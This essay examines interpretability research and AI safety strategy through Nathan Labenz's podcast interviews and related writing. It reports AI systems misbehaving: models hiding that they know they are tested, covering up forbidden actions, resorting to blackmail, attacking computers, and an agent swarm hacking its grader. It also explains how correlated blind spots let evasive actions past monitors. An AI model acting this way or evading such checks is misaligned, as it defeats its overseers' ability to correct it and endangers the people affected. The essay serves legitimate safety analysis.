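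Goodfire had written that the method held up over billions of tokens of training. Labenz asked whether he should expect the same at tens or hundreds of billions. McGrath replied that "you should be worried about everything" and that the result had shifted his opinion without making him certain. His team stopped training when the model became incoherent, and they had not seen the probe fail by then. Labenz's question remains open, because a developer who solved the incoherence could train for much longer.

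Labenz also wanted to know whether the model had become worse at other things. He had played a small part in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, made it broadly malicious. He remembered that those models had also become "really dumb". He also pointed out that a model could avoid hallucinating simply by always saying "I don't know".

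McGrath said they had found essentially no loss of ability, and that the small differences in test scores were almost certainly noise. The figures mostly support this. The trained model scored within about a point of the original on nine of ten standard tests. On the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if the team ran all of them, the drop is probably more than noise, though still small. The model didn't become evasive either. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without corrections in the text and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time.

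Labenz told the founders that he wouldn't have predicted such a good result. McGrath was surprised too. He thought it helped that the probes produced accurate probabilities and graded short passages instead of whole answers, which gives the model more precise feedback on what it did well.

### Interpretability as an independent test

Labenz also asked what the founders would advise if Anthropic wanted their best techniques for a real model. McGrath's first principle was "first, do no harm". Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a test set, keeping its tools out of training and using them afterward to check whether the model is safe. McGrath did not want to disrupt that plan, and said nobody should use Goodfire's methods to train a frontier model at the current level of understanding.

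He said he would change his mind if researchers ran auditing games, like Anthropic's 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective, and showed that auditors do at least as well on a model trained with these methods as on one trained without them. Balsam added that he wouldn't use the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that there may be faults nobody should ever use them to fix. For now Goodfire prefers problems like hallucination, where the stakes are low and the results are easy to measure.

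The case for keeping interpretability tools out of training is that they provide evidence training hasn't shaped, and developers have little other evidence of that kind. Training already selects for good behavior. If developers also train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they can't easily tell whether they have removed the fault or lost the ability to detect it.

On the other side, every kind of training uses an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and whether activations are a worse one than text is an empirical question. Interpretability also includes many tools, and damage to one needn't damage the rest. Goodfire therefore suggests that developers use one set of techniques in training and another for testing. The training tools, such as sparse autoencoders, must be fast enough to run at every step. Developers test a model far less often, so they can use slower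 methods, including AI agents that investigate it at length. McGrath concedes that this solution is hypothetical, and that it is weaker if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks store concepts.

Prasad and colleagues offer some evidence that a tool can survive being used in training. The reward probes chose corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy, though the team compared them in only one run. This result is encouraging for monitoring hallucinations, but the test was far from the auditing game McGrath asked for, in which auditors look for a fault they don't already have a probe for.

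Goodfire also has commercial reasons to continue. Balsam argued that it has a commercial reason to be careful too, because it sells monitors and would ruin that business if its training methods made models unreadable. McGrath said that Goodfire was withholding some details, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it could back out if the work proved dangerous. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the safety of the unpublished methods harder for outsiders to judge.

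Labenz came away from the conversation impressed by how quickly the field had progressed. In his introduction to the episode, he cautioned that the networks are enormous and that researchers do not yet understand most of what happens inside them.

### Preference training since March

In March, Labenz asked about a harder target than hallucination, a model's skill at guessing what will please the people who rate it. He wondered whether training could remove this skill and leave a more honest model. Balsam then hinted at unpublished work on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. McGrath warned that a model also needs the skill to work out what users want, so an engineer would have to change only its use for flattery. Labenz called the complication "dizzying". When he described the method as blocking the unwanted updates, Balsam corrected him,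 saying the aim was to change the training problem so that the gradient no longer pointed toward pleasing the user.

The work came out in June as *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which studied Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. Before training, the researchers ran the answers through a model and recorded which groups of sparse autoencoder features were more active in the preferred ones. They used these groups to predict what the model would learn, then trained it and compared the predictions with the results. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9). For behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompts, the figure was 58 percent.

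Training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers traced this partly to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request presented as fiction. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built Dolci, notes that the researchers could trace this because every pair is public. The researchers also found a cluster of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* points out that nobody would think to write a test for such stories.

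Control proved harder than prediction. Bhalla and colleagues treat inoculation prompting as one of several ways to "explain away" a concept, so that the model has no reason to learn it. Another is to subtract the concept from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × (score for the concept)

The constant λ sets how strongly to discourage the concept, and a negative λ encourages it. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this method, reward shaping, was the only one that fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without causing more refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting, McGrath's favorite illustration in March, gave no consistent improvement on this problem, and the researchers left it out of those results.

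The mathematics behind these methods assumes that concepts are independent, but they often aren't. When the researchers discouraged one kind of formatting, such as bold type, they usually reduced others too, such as emojis and tables. Flattery, the problem Labenz raised in March, was among those the method handled worst. Preference training had taught the model to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and the best intervention didn't reduce this by a statistically reliable amount. On broader tests, stronger reward shaping returned flattery only to roughly its level before preference training, which was already high, and strengthening it further lowered the model's general abilities.

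Goodfire is nevertheless building the technique into Silico, a research platform that costs businesses $1,000 a month per seat, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a later Cognitive Revolution episode with Balsam. As more people use such tools, it will increasingly be up to customers whether to follow the founders' advice about where not to apply them.

One of the June results also bears on McGrath's promise to do no harm. In some runs, the researchers tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model along its refusal direction during training. Afterward, steering along that direction had less effect, and recomputing the direction from the trained model only partly restored it. A different way of steering avoided most of the damage, which supports McGrath's view that the details matter. But the weakened direction shows that training with an interpretability tool can make the tool less effective,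 even when the goal is a safer model.

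## Will interpretability mature in time?

Before the March conversation, Labenz had worked out where tools like Goodfire's might fit into a plan for safe AI. In February 2026, Yale seniors Owen Zhang and Will Sanok Dufallo interviewed him on their podcast, The Intelligence Horizon, and he shared the recording on The Cognitive Revolution. Zhang asked what researchers would have to achieve to avoid disaster, and whether mechanistic interpretability would have to work at scale. Labenz replied that he always asks people for a method that could "really work", one good enough to let him sleep well at night, but that so far "basically, nobody has anything."

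He made an exception for cybersecurity, where engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws. Elsewhere, he expects developers to rely on defense in depth, using many imperfect safeguards at once. They can train a model to misbehave less often, monitor its outputs to catch 90 percent or more of the remaining misbehavior, and ban users who abuse it. His list of safeguards includes two uses of interpretability, monitors that read a model's activations and Goodfire's intentional design. It also includes AI control research and defenses against pandemics, such as wastewater testing and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps like the one he had bought for his son's hospital room. He hoped all this would add up to "a few nines of reliability", though he thought some crazy, bad things would probably still happen.

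### What a few nines would take

Engineers count reliability in nines, so a system that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. Suppose that three safeguards, A, B and C, each miss 10 percent of a model's dangerous actions. The share that gets past all of them is:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses if A did) × P(C misses if A and B did)

If each of the three safeguards misses 10 percent of actions and their failures are independent, 0.1 percent get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which matches Labenz's three nines, or 99.9 percent. If the same actions defeat all three safeguards, 10 percent get through, the same as with one safeguard.

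Real safeguards probably fall in between. Suppose that 2 percent of dangerous actions are of a kind that A, B and C all miss, and that their other failures are independent. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Safeguards | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Three, with independent failures | 0.1 percent |
| Three, with a shared 2 percent blind spot | 2.05 percent |
| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 10 percent and has the same blind spot | 2.00 percent |
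| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 50 percent, independently of the others | 1.03 percent |

The blind spot makes the total about twenty times worse. Adding a good safeguard with the same blind spot hardly helps, while a mediocre one that fails on different occasions halves the total. This is the best argument for giving interpretability a place on Labenz's list. A monitor that reads activations can be useful without being very accurate, as long as it catches some of what the other safeguards miss.

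There is some evidence that interpretability can mature in time. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opened a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a problem Anthropic encountered while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behavior in the tests proved little. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more. In a later audit, of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written explanations of activations to find cases where the model registered that it was in a test but didn't say so.

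Such blind spots may be growing. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can plan something harmful without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads its reasoning and an auditor who reads transcripts will both miss the plan.

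Labenz's two uses of interpretability could also fail together. If a developer uses the same features to shape training and to monitor the finished model, training may make the monitor miss problems, a danger Labenz raised in March. The calculation then has to treat the two safeguards as one. The separate tools that the founders suggested would count as two only if they have different weaknesses. A capable model trying to avoid detection would make things worse, because it would look for what the safeguards miss, and its actions would get past them more often than the average in the table.

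The number of nines needed depends on the harm. If AI systems attempted a thousand dangerous actions a day, three nines would let through about one a day. Society can tolerate a daily fraud, but not the release of an engineered virus. The pandemic defenses on Labenz's list would limit the damage when safeguards fail, though they don't make the AI systems more reliable. His hope that bad events can be contained depends on these defenses as much as on anything inside the models.

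### Ten to ninety percent

When people ask Labenz for his p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity, he usually says 10 to 90 percent. He said in February that he had probably become a little more optimistic over the past few years, but the range is too wide to show the change. It would also be hard for any interpretability result to move his estimate outside that range. He prefers a friend's advice to argue less about the number and more about how to shift it. This is reasonable as a guide to action, since even a 10 percent risk would justify an enormous effort, but an estimate this wide is almost impossible to test.

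He is much more definite about timing. In February he thought it "pretty clearly on the horizon" that AI would do nearly all cognitive work better than the vast majority of people. He expected current methods, especially reinforcement learning, to be enough for most of the cognitive work in the economy. As evidence, he pointed to METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and said its staff were struggling to find long enough tasks. The most likely obstacle he could name was a disaster at the factories that make advanced chips. He could also imagine progress leveling off when AI can do projects that take a person about three months, and said this might be the ideal place to stop.

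Labenz admitted that well-informed people still disagree as widely as ever about what AI will do, which he called one of the strangest things in the world. Some hold that there will always be another bottleneck. He didn't claim to have refuted them, but he argued that nobody has to prove the fast scenario before preparing for it, because the worst mistake would be not to take it seriously enough.

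Events since February have mostly supported his timeline. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In February, Labenz had said the companies expected to bring this about over the next couple of years.

Labenz named no year by which interpretability would be ready, but he did say that the US lead over China wouldn't give researchers enough time. Dufallo had described a strategy he thought common in Washington and San Francisco, in which the United States would keep its lead, then use it to slow down and solve the safety problems just before AI became dangerously capable. Labenz said he hated the idea, partly because the lead is a matter of months. That is a short time for interpretability research. Goodfire published its preference-training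 study in June, three months after Balsam hinted at it on Labenz's show, and the study's best method still hadn't reliably reduced flattery.

More money could help interpretability mature sooner. Labenz complained that the resources going into more powerful AI dwarf those going into every safeguard on his list, and he wanted investment in the safeguards to grow quickly. But McGrath admitted in May 2025 that his field couldn't make good use of a million-dollar training run, which suggests that interpretability researchers were short of ideas more than funds. Their ability to use large sums may be changing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a system of two modules that start as copies of the model under study, and they train both with reinforcement learning. Work like this can use a great deal of computing power on a frontier model.

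### Why Labenz became more hopeful

Little of Labenz's growing optimism comes from interpretability. He started reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI catastrophe, in 2007, and came to expect that AI would have great trouble understanding what people value. He now finds that Claude understands it rather well. He said he would rather give access to his email to Claude than to a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times, although he knew of cases where Claude had resorted to blackmail. He once found the idea of building an AI that loves humanity laughable, and he credited Anthropic with making it seem possible.

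Dufallo objected that the old worry was about systems that pursue goals, and that reinforcement learning is now producing such systems. Labenz called this "a pretty good argument" and said there were still more questions than answers. Later evidence has strengthened Dufallo's argument. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. He also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The good conduct that impressed Labenz may therefore not carry over to situations unlike the ones he has seen.

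Labenz also took comfort from scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, but the most capable systems still need a great deal, so a lone group is unlikely to stumble on a system far beyond everyone else's. He borrowed an analogy from Mark Zuckerberg, who said Meta can keep spammers broadly under control because it has much more computing power than they do. Labenz similarly hoped that several developers of similar strength would watch one another's systems, and that no single AI could take over. He thought the three leading companies were at least reasonably responsible.

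Both of these reasons concern a single system that gets far ahead of the others, but in the incident that alarmed Amodei in 2026, many agents went wrong together. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they probably share the same faults, and a million of them don't check one another the way a million separate minds might. Having several developers helps only if their models fail in different ways, and Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

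The incidents also cast doubt on the firms' monitoring. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, MIT Technology Review reported that swarms from leading firms had disrupted the public internet, often without the firms' knowledge. Still, Amodei says nobody was hurt in the OpenAI case and the economic damage was minimal. That outcome fits Labenz's prediction of crazy but containable events, though Amodei thinks an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe.

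Interpretability played a larger part in Labenz's optimism in 2024 than in 2026. In his 2024 Consistently Candid interview, he presented it as good news in its own right. The interview probably dates from late May or early June, since he mentions a voice feature announced "a couple weeks ago" that matches OpenAI's mid-May announcement. When he introduced the interview on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, he said that progress in technical safety had far exceeded his expectations, and he praised the response of several national governments. By 2026 he treated interpretability as one safeguard among many. He also no longer looked to governments for reassurance, and was backing Anthropic in its dispute with the US Defense Department over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

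Even so, he held in February that the risks would stay serious until people understood how AIs work internally. This is compatible with his optimism, because a danger can shrink and still be serious. But by that standard, nothing he finds encouraging is enough to show that the risks are no longer serious.

### What researchers now expect of interpretability

In April 2025, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for speeding up interpretability research. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, but he would bet only on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

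Amodei hoped for something close to what Labenz means by "really work". People can find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. Amodei suggested that developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. The 2027 goal is much more modest. A tool that reliably found 60 percent of a model's problems would meet it. Such a tool would be a valuable addition to Labenz's list, but a developer couldn't use it to show that a model was safe.

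In 2025 Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He thought partial tools could still help, and his team reorganized its work around that belief. As Smith and colleagues explain, the team now picks problems its members are especially well placed to solve and checks its progress by experiment. Researchers can then tell whether a tool has helped, which was often unclear when the aim was understanding for its own sake. But this approach depends on having something to test against, and researchers can't test a tool on a dangerous fault that today's models don't have.

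Nanda's view supports Labenz's decision to treat interpretability as one layer of several. It fits less well with Labenz's statement that the risks stay serious until people have a solid understanding of AI. If Nanda is right, that understanding may never come, and people will have to decide whether to trust powerful systems without it.

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, published a reply to skeptics of interpretability in 2025. Yet he objected to Cammarata's October argument that networks are more legible than they look, partly because it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. His doubt counts for more because he wants the research to succeed. Cammarata had himself long been pessimistic about detailed understanding, according to *Media Monitor*, and his change of mind drew excited reactions. If Cammarata is right, Labenz's hopes could be met much sooner than Nanda expects,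 but nobody has used the idea to explain a frontier language model from end to end.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026, that over the past year the team had turned toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. When an AI system attacks someone's computers, for example, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time, which interpretability is well suited to study. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes.

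Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it to monitor deployed models. He adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Their role is close to the one Labenz gave internal monitoring in February. Anthropic's use of them shows that such monitors are practical at a frontier company, but the plan could not yet rely on them alone.

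The same announcement is less encouraging about the solid understanding Labenz wants. Anthropic's team is among the best equipped to pursue it but has now made it a lower priority, as Google DeepMind's team did a year earlier. Neither decision proves that full understanding is impossible. Researchers who expect dangerous systems to arrive soon have good reason to work on whatever will be ready first, even if a slower method would eventually achieve more. But if every well-funded team reasons this way, the slower method will take even longer.

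### Buying time

Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Lindsey's team is choosing projects that should produce results within 18 months, so some of those results could come after the danger they are meant to address.

Amodei's answer is to slow down. He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way and researchers could learn little from them about alignment, but that current models give researchers plenty to study. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. AI companies in democratic countries would then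 agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He added that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it and partly on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong.

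Labenz had asked for something similar in February. Though he calls himself a libertarian on most questions, he wanted government to restrain the race between AI companies and to stop them from running extremely risky experiments without transparency. He and Amodei differ more about China. Amodei wants to cooperate on safety but keep export controls, and says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Labenz said he might accept a ban on selling chips to China if Chinese companies could freely rent computing power. He also proposed that the US and China jointly run a laboratory, modeled on the European physics center CERN, where researchers from both countries could work on the most sensitive problems. He would rather bet on people reaching an understanding than on either country being able to control self-improving AI systems.
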